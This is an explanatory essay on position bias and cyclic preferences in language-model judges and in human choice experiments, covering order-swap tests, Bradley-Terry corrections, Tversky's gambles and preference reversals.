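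## Whether a verdict that changes with the order of presentation reports a preference

A judge with position bias may pick answer A when A comes first and answer B when B comes first. Its picks depend on both the content and the order of the answers, but the labels omit the order. The labels can therefore violate asymmetry even if the judge's preferences do not.

One could preserve asymmetry by treating "A in first place" and "A in second place" as different options, as Broome does with Maurice's evenings at home. This doesn't justify order-dependent labels that judge answers against a standard, because an answer's place doesn't affect how accurate or helpful it is. It is more plausible for labels that record what someone prefers. A reader who has just finished A may find B repetitive, or the reverse, so she may accurately report a different preference in each order. Even then, a label that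 leaves out the order misdescribes what she reported.

### A tie, a weak preference or none

The judge may consider the two answers equally good and let their places decide. It may slightly prefer A, but not by enough to outweigh the pull of first place. Or it may have no preference, because it cannot compare the answers or because it ignores what they contain. A simple model helps to tell these cases apart:

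log-odds(choose first) = s(first) − s(second) + b

Here s is the score of an answer and b is the advantage of first place, which is negative if the judge favours second place. Cai, Fan and colleagues (2026), in *DIAL*, apply this model to 21 language-model judges. It is the Bradley-Terry model with one extra term, which the statisticians Roger Davidson and Robert Beaver added in 1977. Let A score 0.4 more than B, and let b be 0.9:

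| | Log-odds that A wins | Chance that A wins |
|---|---|---|
| A first | 0.4 + 0.9 = 1.3 | 79% |
| A second | 0.4 − 0.9 = −0.5 | 38% |
| Average of the two log-odds | 0.4 | 60% |

Averaging the two log-odds gives the judge's preference for A, and half their difference gives b. With only the first row, one would know that the preference and b add up to 1.3, but not how much each contributes.

If A and B were tied, each would win 71 per cent of the time when it came first. With the weak preference in the table, A wins 79 per cent of the time when it comes first and B wins 62 per cent. This gap reaches twice its standard error after about 60 calls in each order. Repeating the calls doesn't help if the judge always gives the same verdict on the same prompt. If such a judge picks the first answer in both orders, the two scores differ by less than b, but either could be higher.

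A judge that considers two answers equal also differs from one that has no preference in how it responds when the answers change. Correcting a mistake in answer A should make a judge that considered them equal more likely to pick A, whether A is shown first or second. A judge that ignores content will keep picking the first answer even if someone replaces it with gibberish.

Some reversals may well come from ties. Zhao and colleagues had models compare the options of multiple-choice questions two at a time, and swapping their order changed GPT-4o's pick in about a third of pairs. Each question has one correct option and three wrong ones, so half of the six pairs consist of two wrong options, which tie on correctness. Since the model had to pick a winner every time, all of its reversals could in principle come from those pairs.

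### How often judges reverse

*BayesJudge* (Zhang, Meng and colleagues, 2026) gave three language models 1,000 pairs of news summaries, each in both orders. The models had to reply with one of three letters, including one for a tie.

| Judge | Changed verdicts | First both times | Second both times | Other changes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 908 | 1 | 794 | 113 |
| GPT-4o mini | 329 | 27 | 273 | 29 |
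| DeepSeek-V4-Flash | 142 | 38 | 68 | 36 |

The last column presumably contains pairs on which the judge declared a tie in one order and picked a winner in the other. In 87 per cent of its changed verdicts, Haiku picked whichever summary came second in both orders. Ties are unlikely to explain this pattern, because Haiku could have declared them.

In the notation used here, Zhang and colleagues estimate b at about −4.7 for Haiku, −1.1 for GPT-4o mini and −0.2 for DeepSeek. At −4.7, the second of two equally good summaries would win 99 per cent of the comparisons that do not end in a tie. Zhang and colleagues consider DeepSeek effectively unbiased, but it probably favours the second summary slightly, because a fair coin would split 106 pairs as unevenly as 68 to 38 less than once in 100 tries.

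A judge can also reverse many verdicts without favouring either place on average. In *LLMAdBench*, Ai, Liu and colleagues (2026) asked eight leading models to compare versions of an answer with an advertisement inserted at different points. Swapping the order of the versions changed 31 per cent of verdicts on average, and 24 per cent for the most stable judge, Grok 4.1. For GPT-5.4's verdicts on which version was better overall, the estimate of b was close to zero. Yet the model reversed 13 per cent of those verdicts when the advertisement carried a "Sponsored" label and 23 per cent when it did not.

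The reversals could occur because GPT-5.4 favours the first position on some pairs and the second on others. They could also come from random errors, in which case the model would also contradict itself when given the same order twice. An error rate of 7 per cent would be enough to produce reversals in 13 per cent of pairs. Ai and colleagues ran each order once, so their swap test cannot separate the two explanations. Repeating the original order would show how often the verdict changes without a swap.

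The reversal rate also depended on the question. With labelled advertisements, GPT-5.4 reversed 13 per cent of its verdicts on which version read more naturally, but 52 per cent on which advertisement it would be more likely to click if it had to click one. A judge picking at random would reverse about half the time, so GPT-5.4 may have no preference about which advertisement to click.

There is much less evidence about people. In the same study, human annotators picked the left-hand version in about 51 per cent of the judgments that were not ties, so they showed little average bias towards either side. On overall preference, Gemini 3.1 Pro picked the first version only 35 to 37 per cent of the time, and Llama 4 Maverick 54 to 59 per cent. But each pair received only one human judgment per question, so we can't tell how many of those judgments would have changed if the order had been swapped.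 Little average bias doesn't rule out many reversals, since GPT-5.4 picked the first version 49 per cent of the time and still reversed many of its verdicts. The human labels in *BayesJudge* can't show the effect of order either, because they come from ratings of each summary on its own.

### Perfect rankings from a biased judge

The transitivity score of a judge that always picks the first option depends entirely on how the researcher orders the options within each pair. The judge gets a perfect score if the order always follows one fixed list, but if there are five options and the order within each pair is random, its verdicts are free of cycles only 12 per cent of the time, the same rate as for a judge that flips a coin.

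Weaker position bias can produce cycles in the verdicts of a judge whose scores are perfectly ordered. Suppose a judge scores A at 0, B at 0.6 and C at 1.2. It adds b to the score of whichever option comes first and picks the higher total, and it sees the pairs as AB, BC and AC:

| b | A or B? | B or C? | A or C? | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | B | C | C | C, then B, then A |
| 0.9 | A | B | C | a cycle |
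| 3 | A | B | A | A, then B, then C |

A bias of 0.9 toward the item shown first is enough to reverse the two small differences but not the large one. A bias of 3 reverses all three, and the judge produces a perfectly transitive ranking that is the exact opposite of the one its own scores imply. This judge would do as well on a transitivity test as the judge with no bias.

The transitivity scores in *Aligning with Logic* have this weakness. The algorithm of Liu and colleagues asks about each pair once, always with the item that comes earlier in the list in first place, so an always-first judge would score 100 per cent. They measured swap consistency separately, using both orders. Four of their ten models got these results when comparing the coherence of summaries:

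| Judge | Sets of five without a cycle | Same pick in both orders | Agreement with human ratings |
|---|---|---|---|
| Zephyr-7B | 87.8% | 52.8% | 61.3% |
| Mistral-7B | 95.1% | 59.9% | 63.6% |
| GPT-3.5 | 82.5% | 67.5% | 66.3% |
| Gemma-2-9B | 94.8% | 78.1% | 73.8% |

Random verdicts would score 12 per cent on transitivity and 50 per cent on swap consistency. Zephyr scores far above chance on transitivity but close to chance on swap consistency. Its verdicts are therefore not random when the order of presentation is fixed, but position bias may account for much of their regularity. The content must also have had some influence, because Zephyr agrees with the human ratings more often than chance.

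Across all ten models, agreement with human ratings on this task has a rank correlation of 0.93 with swap consistency and 0.54 with transitivity. Ten models are a small sample, but Mistral illustrates the difference. It ranks second in transitivity and only seventh in both swap consistency and human agreement.

Zhao and colleagues calculated transitivity separately for each order of presentation. A judge that always picks the first option would still get a perfect score, because its choices form a transitive ranking in one order and the reverse ranking in the other. GPT-4o scored 89 per cent on their transitivity measure, against 59 for random picks, and 67 per cent on swap consistency, against 50.

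Giving each answer its own score makes cycles impossible, but order can still affect the verdict. In *Am I More Pointwise or Pairwise?*, Xu, Hirasawa and colleagues (2026) asked six open-weight models to rate single answers by choosing from a list of described scores. They rotated the list so that every score appeared equally often in every position. With five scores, an unbiased judge would then choose each position 20 per cent of the time. When rating summaries, Gemma-3-27B chose the last position 31 per cent of the time and the first 12 per cent, while GPT-OSS-20B favoured the first. Depending on the judge and dataset, changing the order of the scores changed which answer scored highest for 15 to 41 per cent of prompts. These changes cannot come from the order of the answers, because the judge saw only one at a time.

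### Asking both ways

The simplest remedy is to show each pair in both orders, but the results can be combined in several ways. In the worked example, averaging the log-odds gives the correct 60 per cent for A, while averaging the two probabilities gives 58 per cent. The difference grows with the bias. If b were 3, the averaged probability would be only 52 per cent. Cai and colleagues show that averaged probabilities generally do not fit any single set of Bradley-Terry scores, even if the judge's underlying preferences do.

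Another method is to keep only the pairs on which the judge picks the same answer in both orders. With one independent verdict in each order, the judge in the example would reverse 57 per cent of the time. A would win 69 per cent of the remaining cases, which exaggerates a preference that is really 60 to 40. Recording every reversal as a tie instead understates weak preferences by treating them as indifference.

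Averaging can still be useful. Liu and colleagues used language models to sort summaries by comparing them in pairs. Averaging the probabilities from both orders raised the rank correlation with human ratings from 0.28 to 0.31 for Mistral-7B, and from 0.377 to 0.389 for Llama-3-8B, which had less position bias to begin with. For judges that choose a score from a list, Xu and colleagues found that averaging over a few random orders of the list is enough. Among judges that benefited from averaging over ten orders, three orders gave about two-thirds of the improvement. Liu and colleagues found that asking models to reason before answering was less reliable. It raised Mistral's swap consistency from 60 to 65 per cent but lowered Llama-3-8B's from 76 to 65 per cent.

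### Allowing ties

Forced choices cannot reveal how many pairs are tied. A judge that picks A 60 per cent of the time may prefer A on 60 per cent of occasions and B on 40 per cent, or it may prefer A on 20 per cent, never prefer B, and toss a coin on the other 80 per cent. Zhang and colleagues prove this in general and conclude that measuring ties requires letting the judge declare them.

However, a judge may not use a tie option. The prompt in *LLMAdBench* told models to choose "Tie" when they were unsure which version was better. Mistral Large 3 never chose it when judging the overall quality of versions with labelled advertisements, and it reversed 33 per cent of those verdicts. Haiku's results on the summaries show the same problem. A tie option helps interpret the verdicts of a judge that uses it, but it does not replace a swap test.

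### Estimating b

A researcher can also estimate b for each judge and subtract it, sometimes without showing any pair in both orders. Suppose that, over many calls, the pairs AB, BC and AC each give log-odds of 0.9 in favour of the option shown first. If the model is correct, the first two log-odds add up to s(A) − s(C) + 2b and the third is s(A) − s(C) + b. Subtracting the third from that sum gives b = 0.9, so all three options have the same score.

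Cai and colleagues work out exactly when such a calculation is possible. The comparisons must connect all the options, and there must be a loop of pairs in which the number of steps from the option shown first to the one shown second differs from the number in the other direction. The loop from A to B to C and back to A has two steps of one kind and one of the other. The calculation fails if, for example, one company's answers are always shown first and a rival's always second, because the two kinds of step then alternate around every loop, so their numbers are equal.

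But this shortcut assumes that scores add up along a chain, which implies transitivity. Without that assumption, the same three log-odds could come from a judge with no position bias whose preferences do not fit any scores. Swapping the order within each pair would distinguish these explanations, because A would win only 29 per cent of the time in second place if position bias were the cause, and still 71 per cent if it were not. Testing transitivity therefore requires both orders, since judging a pair in both orders reveals b without a third option.

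Even with both orders, a single value of b corrects verdicts properly only if position has the same effect on every pair, and GPT-5.4's reversals may be a case where it does not. The correction also cannot recover preferences that cannot be inferred from the verdicts. Zhang and colleagues ran their judges at a setting that minimises randomness and recorded one verdict per order. Where Haiku picked whichever summary came second, a large negative b explains its verdicts, but we cannot tell which summary it prefers, if either. *BayesJudge* combines such verdicts with labels from humans and other models, so in these cases its estimate of which summary is better must rest mainly on those labels.

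## Whether people's preferences really run in cycles

Position bias can produce a cycle in a judge's verdicts even when its preferences contain none. Researchers looking for cycles in people's preferences have to rule out this bias, random errors and changes of mind. Most of the evidence comes from choices between gambles, because researchers can repeat such choices many times and pay out real money.

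### Tversky's gambles

In the best-known experiment, Tversky (1969), in *Intransitivity of Preferences*, had students choose between pairs of these gambles, which paid nothing if they lost:

| Gamble | Chance of winning | Prize | Average payout |
|---|---|---|---|
| a | 7/24 | $5.00 | $1.46 |
| b | 8/24 | $4.75 | $1.58 |
| c | 9/24 | $4.50 | $1.69 |
| d | 10/24 | $4.25 | $1.77 |
| e | 11/24 | $4.00 | $1.83 |

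Each card gave the prize in figures but showed the chance of winning only as the black part of a disc. A difference of 25 cents was therefore easier to judge than a difference of 1/24. Tversky expected some students to ignore small differences in the chance of winning and take the larger prize, but to go by the chance when it differed a lot. This rule, a lexicographic semiorder, is the one the employer applied to her job applicants. A student who ignores differences of up to 3/24 would choose as follows:

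| Pair | Difference in chance | Decided by | Choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| a or c | 2/24, ignored | Prize | a |
| c or e | 2/24, ignored | Prize | c |
| a or e | 4/24 | Chance | e |

Tversky first gave 18 Harvard students the four neighbouring pairs and the pair of a and e, three times each, to find people who might follow the rule. Eight preferred the larger prize in at least three of the neighbouring pairs but preferred e to a. These eight came back once a week for five weeks and made each of the ten comparisons 20 times in all. Tversky randomised the left and right positions and mixed in other gambles so that the students would not remember their earlier answers. After each session they played one of their chosen gambles for money.

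The majority choices of six of the eight students ran in cycles, always in the predicted direction. One student chose a over b 75 per cent of the time, b over c 85 per cent, c over d 80 per cent and d over e 85 per cent, but chose e over a 85 per cent of the time. Another described the rule almost exactly in an interview and, when asked whether it might lead to intransitive choices, answered, "I do not think so, but I am not sure."

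Because of the screening, six out of eight is a poor guide to how common cycles are. Tversky also gave the screening test to 36 other students, using three sets of gambles. Thirteen met the criterion with the original gambles, six when the chances of winning were further apart, and eight when the prizes were closer together. Someone choosing by coin toss would meet it about 16 per cent of the time, so chance alone would produce five or six out of 36. Only the original gambles produced clearly more cycles than that.

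In a second experiment, students chose between college applicants described by their intellectual ability, emotional stability and social facility. Tversky again screened the participants, keeping 15 of 36, and spaced the applicants' scores to suit each student's apparent threshold. About 31 per cent of sets of three applicants produced a cycle, compared with the 20 per cent he would have expected from orderly preferences and random variation. However, the instructions encouraged students to use the rule by telling them that intellectual ability was naturally the most important factor and that the scores might not be perfectly reliable. One student, shown a cycle in his own choices, said he must have made a mistake. But when Tversky explained the rule, the student called it a reasonable way to choose and thought he had probably used it.

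### The reanalyses

Tversky found that five of the eight gamblers significantly violated weak stochastic transitivity, which requires majority choices to form an order. But his test used a statistical distribution that does not apply when a hypothesis only sets limits on probabilities, such as "at least one half". Iverson and Falmagne corrected this in 1985 and found only one significant violation. Regenwetter and colleagues counted more than 600 citations of Tversky's paper in 20 years, but fewer than 25 of the correction. In *Violations of transitive preference* (2024), Ranyard, Montgomery and colleagues used more accurate methods and found significant violations by three of the gamblers.

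Even those three may not have had cyclic preferences, because someone whose order changes between occasions can also violate weak stochastic transitivity, as Jim's adviser did. Regenwetter and colleagues therefore tested the data against the triangle inequality, which holds however a person's order changes. Six students' choices violated it, but only one student's did so clearly, and a second was borderline. The student whose percentages appear above also chose a over c 70 per cent of the time and c over e 60 per cent. As proportions, these and the 85 per cent for e over a add up to 2.15, and the triangle inequality allows at most 2. But with 20 choices per pair, the standard error of the sum is about 0.17, so the excess could easily be due to chance.

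Regenwetter and colleagues also reanalysed data from more than 20 other studies. Of 107 sets of choices pooled across people, 12 fell outside the limits, four of them significantly, about as many as chance would produce. But this is a weak test for cycles in individuals, because the orderly choices of most people can hide the cycles of a few.

For their own experiment, they recruited 18 students without screening them. The students made every comparison 20 times for each of three sets of gambles: an updated version of Tversky's, one with equal average payouts, and one with prizes such as sandwiches and film rentals. Two of the resulting 54 sets of choices significantly violated the triangle inequality, again no more than one would expect by chance. But both came from the same student, who may therefore really have had cyclic preferences.

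Birnbaum (2011) objected in *Testing Mixture Models of Transitive Preference* that this test can miss cyclic preferences that sometimes run one way and sometimes the other. The test also assumes that repeated choices are independent, but 15 of the 18 students in the new experiment tended to answer more alike in rounds close together than in rounds far apart, which suggests that their preferences drifted.

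One student who passed the test still repeated the same cycle of four gambles in 12 of 20 rounds. If the student had made each choice independently, based on a preference order that kept changing, the chance of so many repetitions would have been less than 1 per cent. But there are five ways to pick four gambles out of five, which gives such a cycle more chances to appear by luck, and Birnbaum left open whether it was real.

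Despite these objections, Birnbaum agreed that there was very little evidence for the cycles Tversky had reported. He and Gutierrez had tested 327 people on similar gambles and estimated that only 1 per cent truly had cyclic preferences among the three gambles they analysed. He suspected that Tversky's few cases were real, but that they arose because two nearly equal discs looked identical to the students, not because the students followed Tversky's rule.

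### Cycles that people repeat

More recent work has found cycles in a larger minority. Ranyard and colleagues combined Tversky's data with four later versions of his experiment, giving 116 participants, including 26 whom the original researchers had screened out. A model with cyclic preferences was best supported for 41 people, or 35 per cent. For 15 of these, the fitted model violated only weak stochastic transitivity, so changing orders might explain their choices. For the other 26 of the 41, or 22 per cent of all participants, it also violated the triangle inequality. Neither a single order with errors nor changing orders without errors can explain these violations, although a combination of the two might account for some cases.

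These cycles were also fairly predictable. Ranyard and colleagues used people's earlier choices, or their choices in another part of the experiment, to predict that 29 people would show cycles and 31 would not. The data strongly supported a cyclic model for 20 of the first group and five of the second. Chance would not produce such a difference, but it could arise if people switched between preference orders and each person's mixture of orders stayed much the same.

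Tversky's rule turned out to be a poor description of most of these people. A simple formula did better, in which the preference for the larger prize weakens steadily as the gambles get further apart. For the student discussed above, it is

log-odds(choose the larger prize) = 2.52 − 0.98 × d

where d is the number of steps between the two gambles in Tversky's list.

| Steps apart | Actual choices of the larger prize | Formula |
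|---|---|---|
| 1 | 81% | 82% |
| 2 | 65% | 64% |
| 3 | 43% | 40% |
| 4 | 15% | 20% |

This student seems to have considered the chance of winning in every comparison, giving it more weight relative to the prize as the gap grew. Tversky had already shown mathematically that such a method can produce cycles. If someone compares options on three or more attributes, one attribute at a time, and adds up the advantages, transitivity is guaranteed only if every difference counts in proportion to its size. The reply that cycles come from treating similar things as identical may therefore be true of some people, but a person can also produce a cycle while using all the information.

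The highest rates come from gambles that Butler and Pogrebna (2018), in *Predictably intransitive preferences*, designed for the purpose. They gave 100 students 11 sets of three gambles and asked about every pair twice. In the set that produced the most cycles, the options were:

- X: two chances in three of £15, otherwise £3
- Y: £10 for certain
- Z: one chance in three of £27, otherwise £5

A person who always picks the option more likely to pay more would prefer X to Y, Y to Z and Z to X, because the preferred option pays more with probability 2/3, 2/3 and 5/9 respectively. About 60 per cent of students gave a cycle in each round, but most of these cycles ran the other way, with Y preferred to X, Z to Y and X to Z. Twenty-six students gave this reverse cycle in both rounds, and nobody gave the predicted cycle in both.

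Error can account for some of this. Suppose a person has a fixed order and makes independent errors, less than half the time on each pair. Their answers can still form cycles in up to half of all rounds if nearly all the errors fall on one pair. Birnbaum therefore used the repeated questions to estimate how often people erred on each pair. He found convincing evidence of cyclic preferences in three of the 11 sets. An estimated 18 per cent of people truly had the second cycle, averaged over all 11 sets. In the set above, the estimate was 51 per cent, plus or minus about 11 points.

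That last figure needs some caution, because Birnbaum's model assumes that preferences stay the same between rounds, and in this set they seem to have changed. The students ranked the three gambles between the two rounds. Fifty-nine gave the second cycle before the ranking and 39 afterwards. But ranking the gambles hardly reduced the total number of cycles, because 18 students then gave the opposite cycle, which nobody had given before.

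In a follow-up with the same kind of gambles, Birnbaum asked 22 people each question 60 times over 30 sessions. Seven showed significant evidence of cyclic preferences at least part of the time, and 14 showed evidence that their preferences changed. Many people can therefore have the same cycle on one occasion without any of them having it permanently.

Response times provide a different kind of evidence. People tend to decide slowly and err most when two options are almost equally good to them, so a cycle that comes from error should usually contain a slow choice. In *Identifying Nontransitive Preferences*, Alós-Ferrer, Fehr and Garagnani (2024) looked for slow choices in two older experiments, one of which Ranyard and colleagues also reanalysed. They examined cycles in people's majority choices and found that 54 per cent in one experiment and 90 per cent in the other consisted entirely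 of pairs that the person had decided faster than her median. This comparison does not rule out changing preference orders, since someone can choose quickly from whichever order she has that day. But Alós-Ferrer and colleagues also used a stricter method, designed to identify preferences whatever form the noise takes, and concluded that a substantial proportion of the cycles were genuine.

The most frequent cycles in those two experiments ran in the opposite direction to Tversky's. People repeatedly gave up a little of the prize for a slightly better chance of winning, and then accepted a much worse chance for a much larger prize.

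Not every design that should produce cycles does so. Birnbaum, Navarro-Martinez and colleagues (2016), in *Risky Decision Making*, used these gambles:

- A: a 90 per cent chance of $96, 5 per cent of $14 and 5 per cent of $12
- B: a 90 per cent chance of $96 and 10 per cent of $12
- C: an 85 per cent chance of $96, 5 per cent of $90 and 10 per cent of $12

Gamble A is clearly at least as good as gamble B in every respect, and B is clearly at least as good as C, but many people choose C over A because that comparison is harder to follow. If they also chose A over B and B over C, their choices would form a cycle. Very few participants, if any, had such cyclic preferences, and they chose the worse gamble less often as the experiment went on. A cycle here would have included an obvious mistake, unlike a cycle among Tversky's gambles, where every choice gives up one advantage for another.

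The share of people with cyclic preferences thus ranges from almost none to about half, depending on the options. People whose labels contain few cycles for one set of options may produce more cycles when the trade-offs are harder.

### Choosing one gamble and pricing the other higher

A preference reversal looks like another kind of cycle. In 1971 the psychologists Sarah Lichtenstein and Paul Slovic asked people to choose between a fairly safe bet and a long shot, and separately to price each bet. One safe bet offered a 99 per cent chance of winning $4 and a 1 per cent chance of losing $1. The long shot paired with it offered a 33 per cent chance of winning $16 and a 67 per cent chance of losing $2. Both were worth about $3.95 on average. In their first experiment, 127 of 173 participants priced the long shot higher in every pair where they had chosen the safe bet.

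The economists David Grether and Charles Plott doubted that this would persist with real money and better controls. In their 1979 experiment, when people chose the safe bet, they priced the long shot higher 56 per cent of the time without financial incentives and 70 per cent of the time with them. The opposite reversal, choosing the long shot but pricing the safe bet higher, was much rarer.

The conclusion that these people had cyclic preferences assumes that they would choose between a bet and cash in the way their prices suggest. Suppose someone chooses the safe bet over the long shot, but prices the safe bet at $3.50 and the long shot at $5. If her choices matched her prices, she would take the long shot over $4 in cash and $4 over the safe bet, which would complete a cycle.

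In 1990 Tversky, Slovic and Daniel Kahneman tested that assumption by offering people the choices. They looked at reversals in which a cash amount fixed in advance happened to lie between the two prices, like the $4 in this example. Since the person had already chosen the safe bet over the long shot, her two choices involving cash showed where the conflict came from:

| Safe bet or cash? | Long shot or cash? | Explanation | Share of reversals |
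|---|---|---|---|
| Cash | Long shot | Cyclic choices | 10.0% |
| Cash | Cash | Long shot priced too high | 65.5% |
| Safe bet | Long shot | Safe bet priced too low | 6.1% |
| Safe bet | Cash | Both prices wrong | 18.4% |

In the first row, both choices are consistent with her prices, so the three choices form a cycle. In every other row, the choices are transitive and at least one price conflicts with them. In 84 per cent of reversals, people preferred an amount of cash to the long shot but priced the long shot above that amount. "Too high" means only too high compared with their choices, since the experiment could not show whether the choices or the prices better reflected what people wanted.

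Tversky, Slovic and Kahneman suggested that the size of the prize influences a price more than a choice because the prize and the price are both amounts of money. They found the same effect when people compared payments due at different times, with no gambling involved. One of the four pairs was $1,600 in a year and a half or $2,500 in five years. On average, people chose the earlier payment 74 per cent of the time, but put a higher price on the later one 75 per cent of the time.

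Butler and Pogrebna's gambles show that the 10 per cent figure need not hold for other bets. X is a fairly safe bet, Y is cash and Z is a long shot, and half of their students seemed to have the cycle in the first row. People with that cycle could produce a preference reversal without any mispricing. But Butler and Pogrebna also included a set modelled on the usual preference-reversal bets: two chances in three of £12, a certain £7, and one chance in three of £28. Only 8 per cent of students gave a cycle in the first round and 4 per cent in the second, and Birnbaum estimated that none of them truly had cyclic preferences. Mispricing therefore remains the better explanation for ordinary preference reversals.

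### Orderly answers that conflict

Most preference reversals therefore violate a different assumption, which psychologists call procedure invariance. It requires different ways of asking about the same options to give the same order. Answers can violate it even if they are perfectly transitive within each format. The last row of Tversky, Slovic and Kahneman's results is the clearest case:

| Format | Best | Middle | Worst |
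|---|---|---|---|
| Choice | Safe bet | $4 | Long shot |
| Price | Long shot | $4 | Safe bet |

Suppose a dataset combines pairwise labels from both formats. Two labels come from the choices, where the person preferred the safe bet to $4 and preferred $4 to the long shot. A third comes from the prices, where the person valued the long shot above the safe bet. These three labels form a cycle, although the person never gave cyclic answers in either format.

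The same thing can happen if a dataset combines direct comparisons of answers with labels derived from separate ratings. Reversing one of the labels would remove the cycle, but it would also favour one format over the other, and nothing in the labels justifies doing so. If the dataset records how each label arose, one can at least check each format separately for cycles.

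## Whether the cycles of language-model judges are more than error

Language-model judges also produce cycles. Their errors should be easier to study than people's, because a researcher can repeat a question many times, with the options in either order, without earlier answers affecting later ones. However, most studies average the repeated verdicts, which reduces error but hides whether the same cycle recurs.

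### Cycles and near-ties in AlpacaEval

AlpacaEval is a test that ranks models by comparing their answers with those of one fixed model. Ranking models by their results against a common opponent makes sense only if the comparisons are roughly transitive. Xu, Ruis and colleagues (2025), in *Investigating Non-Transitivity in LLM-as-a-Judge*, checked this with answers from 20 models. Their judges, GPT-4-Turbo and GPT-3.5-Turbo, compared answers to the same instruction in both orders, twice each, and they averaged the resulting probabilities. For four sets of three models, they counted the instructions on which the judge's verdicts were intransitive:

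| Models compared | GPT-4-Turbo, with ties | GPT-4-Turbo, cycles | GPT-3.5-Turbo, with ties | GPT-3.5-Turbo, cycles |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All far apart | 3.98% | 0.25% | 21.37% | 1.12% |
| Second and third close | 5.96% | 1.24% | 22.48% | 0.25% |
| First and second close | 3.98% | 0.99% | 22.86% | 1.86% |
| All close | 8.45% | 2.86% | 20.87% | 1.99% |

In the "with ties" columns, an average probability between 0.475 and 0.525 counts as a tie. Three comparisons with three possible results each have 27 possible outcomes. Fourteen of these break transitivity, but only two are cycles. Six others resemble the sugared coffee example, with A tied with B and B tied with C, but A better than C. The last six contain one tie, as when A beats B and B beats C, but A and C are tied. Without the tie band, almost no pair is tied, so the remaining violations are cycles.

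Xu and colleagues conclude that the weaker judge is much less transitive, but this depends on counting ties. Over the four sets, each judge produced cycles on about 1.3 per cent of instructions. The order of presentation changed at least one of GPT-3.5-Turbo's three verdicts on more than 96 per cent of instructions, so many of its averages fell close to one half and counted as ties. If its small leanings had been random, it would have produced cycles 25 per cent of the time. They were evidently far from random, perhaps because, as Xu and colleagues suggest, other fixed biases remained after averaging, such as a bias towards long answers.

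### Whether random error fits

By the formula e(1−e), an error rate of 2.9 per cent in the averaged verdicts would be enough to produce GPT-4-Turbo's highest cycle rate. The formula covers only cycles, but applying it to the rates that include ties would give error rates of about 9 per cent for GPT-4-Turbo and 30 to 35 per cent for GPT-3.5-Turbo.

Random error fits the rest of GPT-4-Turbo's behaviour less well. When the three models were close, swapping the order of the two answers changed its verdict on about 40 per cent of pairs. If those changes came from independent errors, cycles should be half as common as reversals and appear in about 20 per cent of instructions, but they appeared in under 3 per cent. Averaging the two orders would lower the expected figure only if the judge was surer of its correct verdicts than of its mistakes.

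A constant position bias fits better. It can reverse many verdicts, but it helps whichever answer comes first by the same amount. Averaged over both orders, an answer's probability of winning is then above one half exactly when it has the higher score, so averaging would leave no cycles. The few that do remain must come from random error, from a bias that varies between pairs, or from preferences that really are cyclic.

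Xu and colleagues favour the last explanation for some of the cycles. They suggest that a judge's hidden criteria may work like rock, paper, scissors when answers are similar. As evidence, they cite cycles on instructions where swapping the order of the answers changes none of the three verdicts. The closely matched set had 217 such instructions, and one of them had a cycle, which an error rate of half a per cent would account for. The other 22 cycles were among the 588 instructions where the order changed at least one verdict.

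Cycles were also more common when models were similar in quality, but a judge with a stable order would make most of its errors there too. Averaging over all instructions removed the cycles between models. Xu and colleagues do report a milder inconsistency. GPT-4-Turbo's answers won 50 per cent of comparisons with GPT-4o's, and GPT-4o's won 68 per cent against Claude 3 Opus's. The Bradley-Terry model therefore predicts that GPT-4-Turbo's would also win 68 per cent against Claude 3 Opus's, but they won 72. These figures conflict with a single set of scores, but they satisfy even strong stochastic transitivity.

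A cycle between three models did appear when Xu and colleagues used one randomly chosen call per comparison instead of the average. Averaging both orders reduced GPT-4-Turbo's intransitivity, ties included, by 17 to 44 per cent compared with showing each pair in one random order. Averaging slightly increased GPT-3.5-Turbo's intransitivity because it produced so many near-ties.

### Which triples count

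The three judges in *LFQA-HP-1M*, a paper on long answers to questions, seem to produce many more cycles. But its violation rates probably exclude many of the triples that could not have produced a cycle. In one example, the paper classifies a triple as "not testable" when the same answer wins the first two comparisons, since either verdict in the third would complete a ranking.

Let c be the share of cycles among all triples. Every cycle is testable, but if the answers are in random order, only a third of rankings are, namely those in which the answer that appears in both of the first two comparisons ranks in the middle. The reported rate is then

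c / (c + (1 − c)/3) = 3c / (1 + 2c)

A judge that tosses a coin would score 50 per cent on this measure instead of 25. Working backwards from the reported rates gives much smaller errors than the 5 to 19 per cent that would follow if they covered all triples:

| Judge | Reported rate | Cycles among all triples | Error rate needed |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 4.7% | 1.6% | 1.6% |
| Llama-4-Scout | 12.2% | 4.4% | 4.6% |
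| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 15.3% | 5.7% | 6.0% |

Random slips at these rates would explain only a small part of these judges' disagreement with human preferences, which occurred on 31 or 32 per cent of pairs. Some of the disagreement may come from noise in the human labels, and some from consistent differences in preference. GPT-4o picked the longer answer in 248 of the 419 cases where it disagreed with people, and a consistent preference for length doesn't produce cycles.

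### Cycles without sampling noise

Some cycles persist without random error. Buchanan and Foster (2026), in *The Innate Economic Preferences of Language Models*, had 12 models choose between investment portfolios, each described by its expected return and its standard deviation, a measure of risk. For the seven models with public weights, they read the scores from which a model would draw its reply instead of sampling answers. These scores are the same every time the model receives the same prompt. Buchanan and Foster also averaged out the effect of the order in which the portfolios appeared.

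Buchanan and Foster scored only triples in which the first two verdicts formed a chain, such as A over B and B over C. In the seven public models, the third verdict agreed with the chain in 95.7 to 100 per cent of cases, compared with 50 per cent for random verdicts. Qwen 3 8B had the lowest score, so about 4 per cent of its chains formed cycles. Asking the model again would produce the same cycles. Claude 4.5 Haiku, one of the five private models, scored only 85.7 per cent, but they had to estimate its preferences from sampled answers, so some of its cycles may be random.

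Qwen's cycles are therefore more than random error, but they may still be errors of a fixed kind. Buchanan and Foster describe each model's preferences with a simple formula:

value = μ − β(σ² + μ²)

μ is the expected return, σ is the standard deviation and β measures the model's risk aversion. The formula gives each portfolio a single score, so it cannot produce a cycle. It accounts for 89 per cent of the variation in how strongly Qwen preferred one portfolio to the other. Qwen's cycles could come from small distortions in how it processes particular prompts, which would matter most when two portfolios have nearly equal scores. Repeating the same prompts cannot distinguish a constant distortion from a cyclic preference. Rewording them might, because a distortion caused by the wording should change when the wording does.

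### Capability

More capable models produced fewer cycles in at least one large comparison. In *AI Revealed Preferences*, Wang, Lobanova and colleagues (2026) had 20 models choose which of two questions they would rather answer, and then answer the one they chose. The questions came in 20 groups of ten, and each model compared every pair within a group once, which gives 2,400 triples per model. The correlation between a model's score on a general capability index and its rate of cycles was −0.67.

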